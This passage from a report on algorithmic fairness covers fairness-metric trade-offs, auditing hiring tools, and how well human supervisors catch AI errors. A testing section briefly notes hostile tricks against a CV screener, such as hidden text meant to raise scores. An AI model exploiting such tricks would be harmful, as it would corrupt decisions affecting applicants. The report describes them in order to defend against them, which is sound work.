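With a predictive value of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2, the last two factors come to 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A, whose base rate is 50 per cent, and one-third for group B, whose base rate is 25 per cent. The false positive rates are therefore 20 per cent for group A and 6.7 per cent for group B. A more accurate tool could lower both, but as long as the two groups have the same predictive value and the same miss rate, group A's false positive rate will be three times group B's.

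An assessor who insisted on equal false positive rates would have to give up either equal predictive values or equal miss rates. If the employer raised group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent and kept its miss rate the same, the tool would select 90 people who could not do the job alongside 120 who could, and predictive value in that group would fall to 57 per cent. The employer could instead lower group A's false positive rate to 6.7 per cent and keep its predictive value at 80 per cent, but the tool would then select only 80 of the group's 300 capable people, a miss rate of 73 per cent.

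In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates and everything else equal, the formula gives a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for Black defendants.

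She then calculated how such a gap affects sentences under a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between groups is the gap between the two penalties multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the penalties are one and three years, and the false positive rates are 20 per cent for group A and 6.7 per cent for group B, people in group A who would not reoffend would serve about three months more on average than those in group B.

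Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) studies three conditions that such scores might meet. Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, 70 per cent of the people with a score of 0.7 have the trait being predicted, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the positive class requires people with the trait to have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people without it. The paper proves that scores can meet all three conditions only if they predict perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

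The hiring example shows why. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of capable people in each group. Let y be the average score of capable people and x the average score of the others, and suppose both averages are the same in the two groups. In group A, 300y + 300x = 300, so x = 1 − y. In group B, 150y + 450x = 150, so x = (1 − y)/3. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which means prediction is perfect. The argument holds for scores from any source, so an employer could not avoid the conflict by replacing the tool with recruiters.

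### Replies to the impossibility results

One reply is that exact equality is unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups and found many possible models that came close to equality on false positives, false negatives and predictive value together, even when base rates differed moderately. Experiments on five real datasets supported this. They also found that having fewer loans or interviews to give out can make more models acceptable.

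In the hiring example, suppose the assessor tolerates gaps of up to ten percentage points. A tool with a predictive value of 85 per cent and a miss rate of 25 per cent in group A, and 75 and 15 per cent in group B, would have false positive rates of about 13 and 9 per cent, so it would pass on all three measures. This is compatible with the finding by Kleinberg and colleagues that near-equality requires either nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates, because how close to perfect or equal these must be depends on the tolerance. The assessor must also justify the tolerance, since false positive rates of 3 and 1 per cent differ by only two points, although one group suffers the error three times as often.

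Greater accuracy can also ease the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) proved in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* that certain weighted gaps between groups always add up to a "total unfairness budget". For yes-or-no outcomes, this budget is the mean squared error of the scores multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the trait being predicted is distributed between groups. That measure is one group's share of the people with the trait minus its share of the people without it.

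Group A makes up two-thirds of the capable applicants (300 of 450) and 40 per cent of the others (300 of 750), a difference of 0.267. Overall, 80 per cent of selected applicants and 12 per cent of rejected applicants are capable, which gives a mean squared error of 0.126. The budget is therefore about 0.034. The gap in false positive rates accounts for 0.014. The remaining 0.020 comes from a gap among the rejected applicants, where 20 per cent of those in group A are capable, compared with 6.7 per cent of those in group B. An assessor who checked only the predictive value among selected applicants would miss that gap.

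An adjustment that leaves the error unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another, and one that makes the scores less accurate increases the total. In experiments on COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one gap tended to widen another. This is a good reason to look for better data before adjusting a tool's outputs. However, the total is a net figure, so large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. The result also assumes that scores are calibrated for the population as a whole, and it changes for outcomes with many values, such as performance ratings. For these outcomes, calibration and balance can sometimes coexist, but greater accuracy can also increase the total.

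Some philosophers deny that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines people who each receive a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and are then assigned at random to two rooms. A predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one-half. In room A, 12 people have coins with a 75 per cent chance and 8 have coins with a 12.5 per cent chance. In room B, 10 have a 60 per cent chance and 10 have a 40 per cent chance. Half the coins in each room land heads, yet the false positive rates are 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, and the miss rates are 10 and 40 per cent. Nobody is treated unfairly because of their room. Of the eleven statistical criteria Hedden considers, the example therefore leaves only calibration as a possible requirement of fairness.

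Hedden argues convincingly that a fair tool need not have equal error rates. His argument is much weaker as a defence of a real tool, because race and sex are not randomly assigned and both can affect the data that a tool uses. Hedden accepts this, and allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. His defence of calibration also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports an objection by Hu, who argues that scores calibrated for men and women, or for Black and white people, will still be miscalibrated for some other group unless they are perfect. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring people do not think miscalibration entails unfair bias.

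A more practical objection is that error rates depend on people who were never close to the decision threshold. Statisticians call this infra-marginality. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) warns that it makes it hard for an assessor to tell whether a gap in error rates comes from discrimination or from different distributions of risk. Suppose 600 more people from group A apply for the job in the example, none of them close to qualified, and the tool rejects them all. Group A's false positive rate drops from 20 to 6.7 per cent and its selection rate from 50 to 25 per cent. Both rates now equal group B's, although the tool treats every original applicant as before.

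*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) recounts an extreme case in which a tool applies the same sound rule to everyone but has very different error rates for two groups. Professional thieves have a 90 per cent chance of reoffending and amateurs a 10 per cent chance, and the tool predicts that only the professionals will reoffend. In a group of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, the false positive rate is 53 per cent and the miss rate is 1 per cent. In a group of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs, the false positive rate is 1 per cent and the miss rate is 53 per cent. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. It adds that in criminal justice, base rates differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups.

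All these arguments take base rates as given, but an assessor should not. The COMPAS figures count people whom the authorities caught, and policing affects who gets caught. In hiring, managers' ratings may decide who counts as capable. The tool can also change base rates. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the usual assumption that people behave the same however the tool classifies them. For example, if people in group B come to expect rejection and stop training for the job, the tool will have helped cause the difference in base rates that its makers cite to defend it.

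### Choosing a measure

The choice should depend on which error does the harm. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) concludes that practitioners must make the ethical trade-off explicitly, according to the context. False positives matter most to the people a tool assesses when it leads to punishment, while misses matter more when it offers help. Bell and colleagues describe a school that uses predictions to offer tutoring, where administrators might want both equal miss rates and equal numbers of privileged and underprivileged pupils.

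In hiring, capable applicants whom the tool rejects have the strongest complaint, which is a reason to measure the miss rate. But the miss rate and the false positive rate both depend on how rejected applicants would have performed, which employers do not learn. Employers can calculate predictive value from the people they hired. They could estimate the other two rates by also hiring a random sample of rejected applicants, but few would do so. The impact ratio is therefore a reasonable warning sign, as long as someone then checks whether the selection criteria predict performance.

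The assessor should choose the measure before seeing the results, because with eleven criteria available, a vendor can usually find one that its tool satisfies. Publishing the underlying counts would also let a critic calculate the measures the vendor left out.

### Fair stages can make an unfair system

Most hiring systems make several decisions, and the whole system can fail the four-fifths rule even if each decision satisfies it. If 50 per cent of group A and 42 per cent of group B pass a CV screen, the impact ratio is 0.84, which satisfies the rule. Suppose an online test then passes the same percentage of each group's remaining applicants. The system selects 25 per cent of group A and 17.6 per cent of group B, so its impact ratio is 0.84 × 0.84, or 0.71, which is below four-fifths.

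The ratios multiply because an applicant has to pass every stage, so small disadvantages can accumulate. Five stages with a ratio of 0.95 each would give an overall ratio of 0.77. The recruiter's tool described at the start of this report combined a model with a ratio of 0.9 and an employment-gap rule with a ratio of 0.74, for an overall ratio of 0.67.

The calculation works only if both stages disadvantage the same group and the second ratio covers the people who passed the first stage. If the test disadvantaged group A by the same amount, each stage would still have a ratio of 0.84, but the two groups would end up with equal selection rates. If a vendor tried both stages on all applicants and both rejected the same people, the overall ratio would be 0.84. An assessor who has only the separate ratios cannot tell which case applies, and needs to count the people who enter the system and those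 who come out.

Dwork and Ilvento (2018) studied this problem in general terms in *Fairness Under Composition*. They mostly used individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances of each outcome. They proved that classifiers can each satisfy this requirement and still violate it when combined. Seemingly unfair parts can also form a fair system, so testing the parts separately can't establish whether the whole system is fair.

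The main example is online advertising. A job advertiser and a seller of household goods compete for one space on a web page. The seller bids heavily for new mothers and outbids the job advertiser, so fewer women see the job. The job advertiser notices the gap and raises its bids for all women. It then reaches more women without children, and the overall figures for men and women become equal, but new mothers still do not see the advertisement. The job advertisement would pass a test that compares only men and women, and the advertiser may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent.

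Applying to several employers can also create a gap between groups. Suppose everyone in group B has a 75 per cent chance with each employer, while half of group A has a 100 per cent chance and the other half has a 50 per cent chance. Both groups average 75 per cent per application. After two applications, the chance of at least one offer is about 94 per cent in group B but 87.5 per cent in group A, because the second application doesn't help people who were already certain of an offer. The relevant result here is whether a person gets at least one offer, which an audit of a single employer doesn't measure.

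The order in which people are considered can also make a system unfair. A recruiter who reads applications as they arrive and stops once she has ten good candidates may judge each one fairly, but people with friends at the company hear about the job sooner, so their applications are read first. Dwork and Ilvento show that randomly shuffling a known list of applicants before applying a fair classifier solves this problem. For the competing advertisers, they propose choosing at random which advertiser gets to consider each person. This preserves fairness, but fewer people see an advertisement, so the platform would earn less.

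### Pooling can hide bias or create it

An auditor who counts only the people entering and leaving the system can still go wrong by combining different jobs. In this example, the same tool handles applications for two:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Job 2 | 30 of 300 (10%) | 14 of 200 (7%) | 0.70 |
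| Both jobs | 130 of 500 (26%) | 119 of 500 (23.8%) | 0.92 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule for each job but passes comfortably overall. Group B does worse in both jobs, but more of its members applied for job 1, where everyone's chances are much better. That advantage almost cancels the tool's effect in the pooled figures. This pattern is known as Simpson's paradox.

Pooling can also produce a false alarm. If job 1 selected 50 per cent of both groups and job 2 selected 10 per cent of both, each job would treat the groups equally. But if group A sent 300 of its 500 applications to job 1 and group B sent only 200 of its 500, the pooled selection rates would be 34 per cent for group A and 26 per cent for group B, a ratio of 0.76.

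The auditor can correct for this by comparing the groups as if they had applied for the same mix of jobs. If half of each group's applications went to each job in the table, group A's selection rate would be 30 per cent and group B's 21 per cent, which restores the ratio of 0.70. This is the right comparison if applicants chose the jobs freely. If the employer's website steered group B towards the job with the lower selection rate, the correction would remove part of the bias the auditor is looking for. New York lets auditors pool results across employers as well as jobs, so both problems could affect the ratios published there.

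### How many people a test needs

The usual reason for pooling is that separate groups are too small. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 10 per cent for group A and 8 per cent for group B, exactly at the four-fifths threshold. By convention, statisticians want a test that gives a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time when there is no difference (the significance level) and detects a real difference of the stated size 80 per cent of the time (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

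n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the selection rates and 7.85 reflects the chosen significance and power. With 0.10 and 0.08, the brackets come to 0.1636 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the test needs about 3,200 people per group. Higher selection rates make the same ratio easier to detect. Telling 50 per cent from 40 per cent takes only about 385 people per group.

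Few employers have enough applicants to test intersectional groups, such as women of a particular ethnic origin. If such a group makes up 4 per cent of applicants, an employer needs 80,000 applicants to get 3,200 from that group. With only 400 people in each of the two groups, the test would detect the gap between 10 and 8 per cent about one time in six, so a finding of "no significant difference" would give almost no reassurance.

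Applying the four-fifths rule without a significance test causes the opposite error. If a tool gives everyone the same 10 per cent chance of selection and each group has 100 applicants, the lower selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the higher one more than half the time by luck alone. Hedden avoids this problem by defining fairness criteria in terms of expected rates, but an auditor has only the observed ones. Testing many groups also increases the number of false alarms. Ten independent tests at the 5 per cent level have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Stricter thresholds reduce that risk but require still larger samples.

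An auditor with small groups can compare people within each job and then combine those comparisons, which uses more data without mixing jobs that have different selection rates. She should also report the range of ratios that the data are consistent with. A ratio of 0.85 that could plausibly be anything from 0.5 to 1.4 is weak evidence for or against bias.

### Guessing race or sex

All these calculations need data on race or sex, which were incomplete in most of New York's published audits. National figures may also become scarcer, because in July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the EEO-1 to EEO-6 reports, which include employers' figures on the race and sex of their workers. Those reports describe workforces, not applicants, so they cannot replace an employer's own records.

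An auditor who has no records of people's sex or race can infer them. First names give a fair indication of sex. US analysts often calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from how common their surname is in that group and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood. Some then assign each person to the most likely group, while others use the probabilities as weights.

Wrong guesses about which group people belong to usually make the groups' selection rates look more alike. Suppose the true selection rates are 50 and 35 per cent, a ratio of 0.70, and one-fifth of the people whom the auditor assigns to each group belong to the other. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets selected, the measured rates will be 47 and 38 per cent. The ratio rises to 0.81, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

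Mistakes in assigning applicants to groups can also exaggerate the gap if they are related to selection. Suppose both groups have 400 applicants, and group B's true selection rate is again 35 per cent. The auditor recognises 300 of group B's members by their names, and the tool, which also responds to those names, selects 30 per cent of them. She wrongly assigns the other 100 to group A, and the tool selects half of these. The measured rates are then 50 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B, a ratio of 0.60 instead of the true 0.70. An auditor who does not know how the errors arose therefore cannot tell whether they make the measured gap too large or too small.

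If she knows the error rate and has reason to think the mistakes are unrelated to selection, she can correct for them. With one-fifth of each group wrongly assigned, the measured gap is 60 per cent of the true gap, so she divides it by 0.6. But the smaller gap is harder to detect. Telling 10 per cent from 8 per cent would take about 8,900 people per group instead of 3,200. To learn the error rate, she has to ask at least a sample of the applicants for their race or sex and compare their answers with her guesses, among both selected and rejected applicants.

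## When a human supervisor can catch a machine's errors

GAO suggests a high level of human supervision when tests cannot show whether a system is robust. The AI Act and M-25-21 both require people who can step in. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), calls such oversight effective if it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes". Even careful supervisors can fall short of that standard, because they make mistakes too.

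Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the supervisor catches, and f the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. If every override of an error corrects it, the error rate after her review is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term counts the errors she misses and the second counts the ones she adds. Suppose she catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of correct outputs. If the system gets 5 per cent of 10,000 decisions wrong, it makes 500 errors. She corrects 300 of them and misses 200, but she also overturns 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions. That leaves 485 wrong decisions, so the error rate falls only from 5 to 4.85 per cent.

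With a better system that makes only 100 errors, she corrects 60, misses 40 and adds 297. Her review raises the error rate from 1 to 3.4 per cent. Even if she caught every error, her own 297 mistakes would leave the rate at about 3 per cent.

Review reduces the number of errors only if e/(1 − e) is greater than f/d. For this supervisor, the system must err more than about 4.8 per cent of the time. Her review could therefore reduce errors when a tool is new but add to them after the vendor improves it, even if she works just as carefully. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* reports that teams of people and AI often do worse than the AI alone, and attributes this to the way people deal with highly reliable systems.

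The formula counts all errors equally, but they are often not equally harmful. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the review would still be worthwhile if each error she corrected did more than about five times the harm of each one she added. A missed tumour could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary second scan. But catching an error does not always correct it, because a doctor who rightly rejects a diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

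### Why people miss rare errors

The two rates d and f are linked. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to explain the link. The theory separates two reasons a person might miss an error. Sensitivity is how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is how readily she reports an error, given the evidence she perceives.

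Imagine that each output looks more or less suspicious to the supervisor, and that she overrides it if the suspicion passes some threshold. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more errors and also overturns more correct outputs. The standard model represents the suspicion for each kind of output as a bell curve, with both curves equally wide, and measures sensitivity as the distance between their centres. Catching 60 per cent of errors while overriding 3 per cent of correct outputs corresponds to a distance of 2.13 standard deviations. The same person could get any of these results by moving her threshold:

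| Threshold | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Final error rate if the system errs 5% of the time | Final error rate if it errs 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 10% | 10.5% | 10.1% |
| Medium | 60% | 3% | 4.85% | 3.4% |
| High | 38% | 0.7% | 3.8% | 1.3% |
| Very high | 14% | 0.06% | 4.4% | 0.9% |

When only 1 per cent of outputs are wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall lets 86 per cent of the system's errors through. A supervisor who misses most of them may therefore be responding sensibly to what she can see. Telling her to be more suspicious would only lower her threshold. To catch more errors without rejecting more correct outputs, she needs greater sensitivity, which depends on the information she gets. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three preconditions: the relevant cue must be available, she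 must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. For example, the recruiter must recognise that a blank date field is a parsing failure.

Much of the evidence on rare errors comes from visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which cutting the share of images with a target from 50 to 1 per cent raised the miss rate from 7 to 30 per cent. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers consistently attribute such changes mainly to a higher threshold for reporting a target, with little loss of sensitivity. Professional radiologists and security officers show much the same pattern as novices.

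Checking a CV differs from searching an X-ray, and the effect also seems to depend on feedback. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments on road hazards and on identifying abnormal blood cells in which the threshold rose only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. A recruiter seldom gets that feedback, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate how far her threshold would rise. Experience can also lower the threshold. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment with people supervising AI agents, found suggestive evidence that they check the next task more closely after a visible failure, though the effect appeared to fade quickly.

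Remedies have been disappointing. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including making people work in pairs and forcing them to slow down. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it worked by lowering people's threshold for reporting a target.

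### Bainbridge's ironies

Engineers faced this problem in chemical plants and cockpits decades before the AI Act. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that automating a process leaves people with the tasks that designers could not automate, including watching for faults. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore need an alarm to detect faults, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Having operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can write down numbers without taking them in, just as a recruiter can tick a box marked "reviewed" without paying attention.

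Taking over from a machine is also harder than running the process by hand. Something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal, but she has had little practice. She also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get one. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later operators would not have. The most successful systems, where people rarely intervene, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

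The hardest of these problems arises when an organisation installs a computer because human judgement is inadequate for a task. It cannot sensibly ask a person to check each decision with that same judgement. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The argument is strongest when the person and the computer have the same information. A recruiter may be worse than the tool at ranking applicants but still correct it when she has information it lacks, for instance after phoning an applicant whose employment dates the parser lost.

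Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a control system can compensate for a growing fault and hide it until the fault is beyond anyone's control. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a pace and by a method people can follow, even if another method is more efficient. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. The one remedy that worked in visual search has this problem, but an employer could probably avoid it by planting errors only in announced training sessions.

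### What a supervisor needs

Poor sensitivity is only one way for supervision to fail. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, which the hiring example can illustrate.

| Condition | Meaning | How the recruiter could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | She can reject people on her screen but cannot restore those the gap rule removed |
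| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | She sees a score of 71 but not the missing dates |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it out | She is exhausted after hours of similar files |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Her bonus depends on filling posts quickly |

Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each condition is enough, because that depends on the setting. The conditions are therefore more useful for diagnosing a failure than for measuring one. A low catch rate could mean that any of the four is unmet. For example, training a recruiter in how the model works will not help if the recruiter has no button for restoring an applicant.

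On their account, a person who meets the first three conditions is also morally responsible for the result. So a recruiter who could neither see nor restore the removed applicants is not to blame for losing them, even if the written procedure names her as the supervisor.

Some safeguards have side effects. A supervisor who sees the system's output first may notice mainly the facts that agree with it, so it can help if she forms her own view beforehand. But this seems to make people less accepting of the system, and the recruiter with 18 seconds per applicant does not have time for it. Holding supervisors accountable for their decisions can make them more attentive, but if they have to file a report only when they override the tool, they may let doubtful outputs stand. Requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals as well would reduce the incentive to approve.

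Role conflicts are harder to remove. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both prevent unfairness and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who seem less suitable, she cannot do both jobs properly.

Sending the supervisor only the doubtful cases is more promising. Suppose the system makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a filter picks out 1,000 cases that contain 80 of those errors. With the same catch and override rates as before, she corrects 48 errors, misses 32 and wrongly overrides about 28 correct decisions. The filter missed another 20 errors, so about 80 decisions are wrong in total, or 0.8 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent if she reviews everything. She also has ten times as long for each case. The gain depends entirely on how well the filter picks out errors, so somebody still has to check a sample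 of the other 9,000 cases.

Sterz and colleagues describe one such filter, called conformal prediction. The system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, restricting people's choice this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

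### Three aims and three layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 interdisciplinary seminar, distinguishes three aims of supervision, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection requires the person to spot a bad output and decide whether to override it. Synergy means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone, so they must also leave good outputs in place. In the formula, error detection raises d, while synergy also requires a low f. An employer that has promised only a handover should not present it as a check on individual decisions.

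Gaube and colleagues also divide supervision into at least three layers. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs, as when a radiologist amends an AI-generated report. Systemic oversight covers many outputs over days or weeks and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, and might be the job of a hospital officer who can order a model to be retrained.

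Supervisors often can't see group bias in real time. In the hiring example, the gap rule removed three times as many women as men, but a recruiter who checked each removed file might find that the rule had worked as written every time. The pattern appears only when someone counts the removals by sex. Both that count and the remedy, which is to change the rule itself, belong to the systemic layer. Compliance staff could find the pattern in an audit and insist on the change.

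The person who does the counting must also first choose a definition of unfairness. Langer and colleagues stress that nobody can detect unfairness without one, and the common definitions conflict when base rates differ between groups. If a small employer has too few applicants for a useful comparison, the vendor may have to monitor results across its customers.

Layers work only if information moves between them. A recruiter who keeps finding blank date fields should be able to report them to whoever maintains the parser, because correcting one CV doesn't fix the problem for the next applicant. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two designated supervisors might each leave a problem to the other. The exercises show that the framework can expose gaps in a plan, but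 they did not measure whether it reduces errors.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that better job descriptions will be enough. He examined 41 policies from around the world and found two flaws. First, people cannot reliably supervise algorithms as the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, because the promise of a human check gives agencies and the public a false sense of security. When something goes wrong, vendors and agencies can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

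The second flaw can do harm even when supervision removes some of a tool's errors. Suppose an agency's caseworkers get 8 per cent of decisions wrong, and a new tool gets 15 per cent wrong. If staff review the tool's decisions with the catch and override rates used above, the final error rate is about 8.6 per cent. The agency can truthfully report that human review removed over 40 per cent of the tool's errors, although its decisions were slightly better before it bought the tool. If the agency would not have bought the tool without the promise of review, the review requirement has led to more errors.

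Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show empirical evidence that its proposed form of human supervision works. Then the public must be able to review that justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. This moves the burden of proof from the employee who has to approve the tool's output to the organisation that chose the tool. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his comment that supervisors have many cases and a tight schedule.

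Supervisors often have information the system lacks. They may know that a form is out of date, or meet the person the decision concerns. Sterz and colleagues regard the evidence on supervision as mixed, and cite studies in which operators identified a system's errors. Supervisors' extra information is a good reason to let them override the system, but a weak reason to make them review everything, because a caseworker who knows only what is on the screen has little to add.

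Employers can also train and equip their supervisors. Practice with examples of a system's mistakes can make people better at finding them later. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings made people less likely to take on an AI system's bias. But such measures have not helped consistently, and a warning could simply make people more willing to override the system, even when it is right. An evaluation therefore needs to count wrong overrides as well as caught errors.

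The design of the supervisor's task also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades. These are the participants' impressions, but they are consistent with the arithmetic of sending people only doubtful cases.

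The strongest reply to Green concerns appeals. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and an agency that removed people from the process would leave a rejected applicant with nobody to persuade. Appeals also suit human reviewers better than routine checks, because the applicant brings new information and people who appeal are more likely to have been wronged. If 30 per cent of the decisions under appeal are wrong, the supervisor from the first example would cut that to about 14 per cent. Appeals still miss people who do not know that a tool rejected them, and a right of appeal helps little if the backlog runs to years.

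These replies are all compatible with Green's demand for evidence before adoption, and the case for training depends on such evidence. The harder objection to his proposal is the cost of the tests, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* also raises for regulators. An agency could start by giving its staff a normal day's workload that includes cases with known answers, then counting the errors they catch and the correct outputs they overturn. It would have to repeat the test after a major update, because reviewers who improved the old system's results could make a more accurate system's results worse.

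## Tests of robustness and bias before deployment

An organisation that finds a fault before deployment does not have to rely on a supervisor to catch it later. Testers look for faults by running the complete system on new data, under difficult conditions and against people who try to fool it.

### From new data to the full workflow

The basic robustness test uses held-out data, cases the developer kept out of training. A model can do well on its training cases by memorising them, so only new cases show whether it has learned anything general. How the developer divides the data also matters. If the maker of a hiring tool picks test CVs at random, the training data may include other applicants for the same vacancies. Training on applications up to 2024 and testing on those from 2025 is more realistic, because the tool will assess people who apply after it is built.

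Testers should also try the system on data that differ systematically from the training data, such as CVs from another country, and report those results separately. If a tool judges 95 per cent of 900 ordinary CVs correctly but only half of 100 foreign ones, its overall accuracy is still 90.5 per cent.

Stress tests put the system under harder conditions, such as thousands of applications in an hour, damaged files or missing fields. Hostile tests look for ways to fool it, such as hidden text in a CV. Suppose a tester tries 300 CVs with hidden text and none of them gets a higher score as a result. If those CVs were a random sample of such tricks, she could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of the tricks succeed (the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests). But applicants do not choose tricks at random, and an applicant who finds just one that works can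 share it. The employer therefore also needs testers who keep looking for new tricks.

To test the full workflow, a tester submits CVs as an applicant would and checks who appears on the recruiter's screen. She can submit the same CV in ten different layouts. Because the content is identical, any difference in the outcome is a fault, whether or not the applicant would be good at the job. This test would expose a parser that cannot read two-column layouts.

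### Ceiling and floor

A tool built on a language model can also give different answers to identical input, so testers need to run each case several times. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) at Google put each question to 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic six times. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, with an original and three variants that change details like names or layout but keep the same logic.

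The researchers distinguish a model's ceiling, the chance that at least one of several answers is right, from its floor, the chance that all of them are. If c of a model's n answers to a question are right, and a tester draws k of them at random, then

ceiling = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

floor = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose a model answers correctly five times out of six, and the tester draws four answers. Every possible draw contains a right answer, so the ceiling is 100 per cent. Only 5 of the 15 possible draws leave out the wrong answer, so the floor is 33 per cent. For a group of four questions, the floor is the chance that all 16 answers are right.

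The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. For groups of questions, their ceiling was 100 per cent and their floor averaged 86 per cent. Models with similar accuracy on a single try could have very different floors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91 per cent on a single try and had a floor of 63 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98 per cent and had a floor of 92 per cent.

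If a model with 97 per cent accuracy made its errors at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61 per cent of the time. The actual rate was higher because the errors were concentrated on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. Repeating a question exposes inconsistency, but a model that gets it wrong every time looks consistent, so testers have to vary the questions too. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the models gave only 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. An employer that uses one company's model to check another's could therefore miss errors that both make.

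Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its floor rose from 55 to 98 per cent on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only from 67 to 70 per cent on vision. A hiring tool that reads scanned CVs may therefore need a better way of reading them more than it needs longer reasoning.

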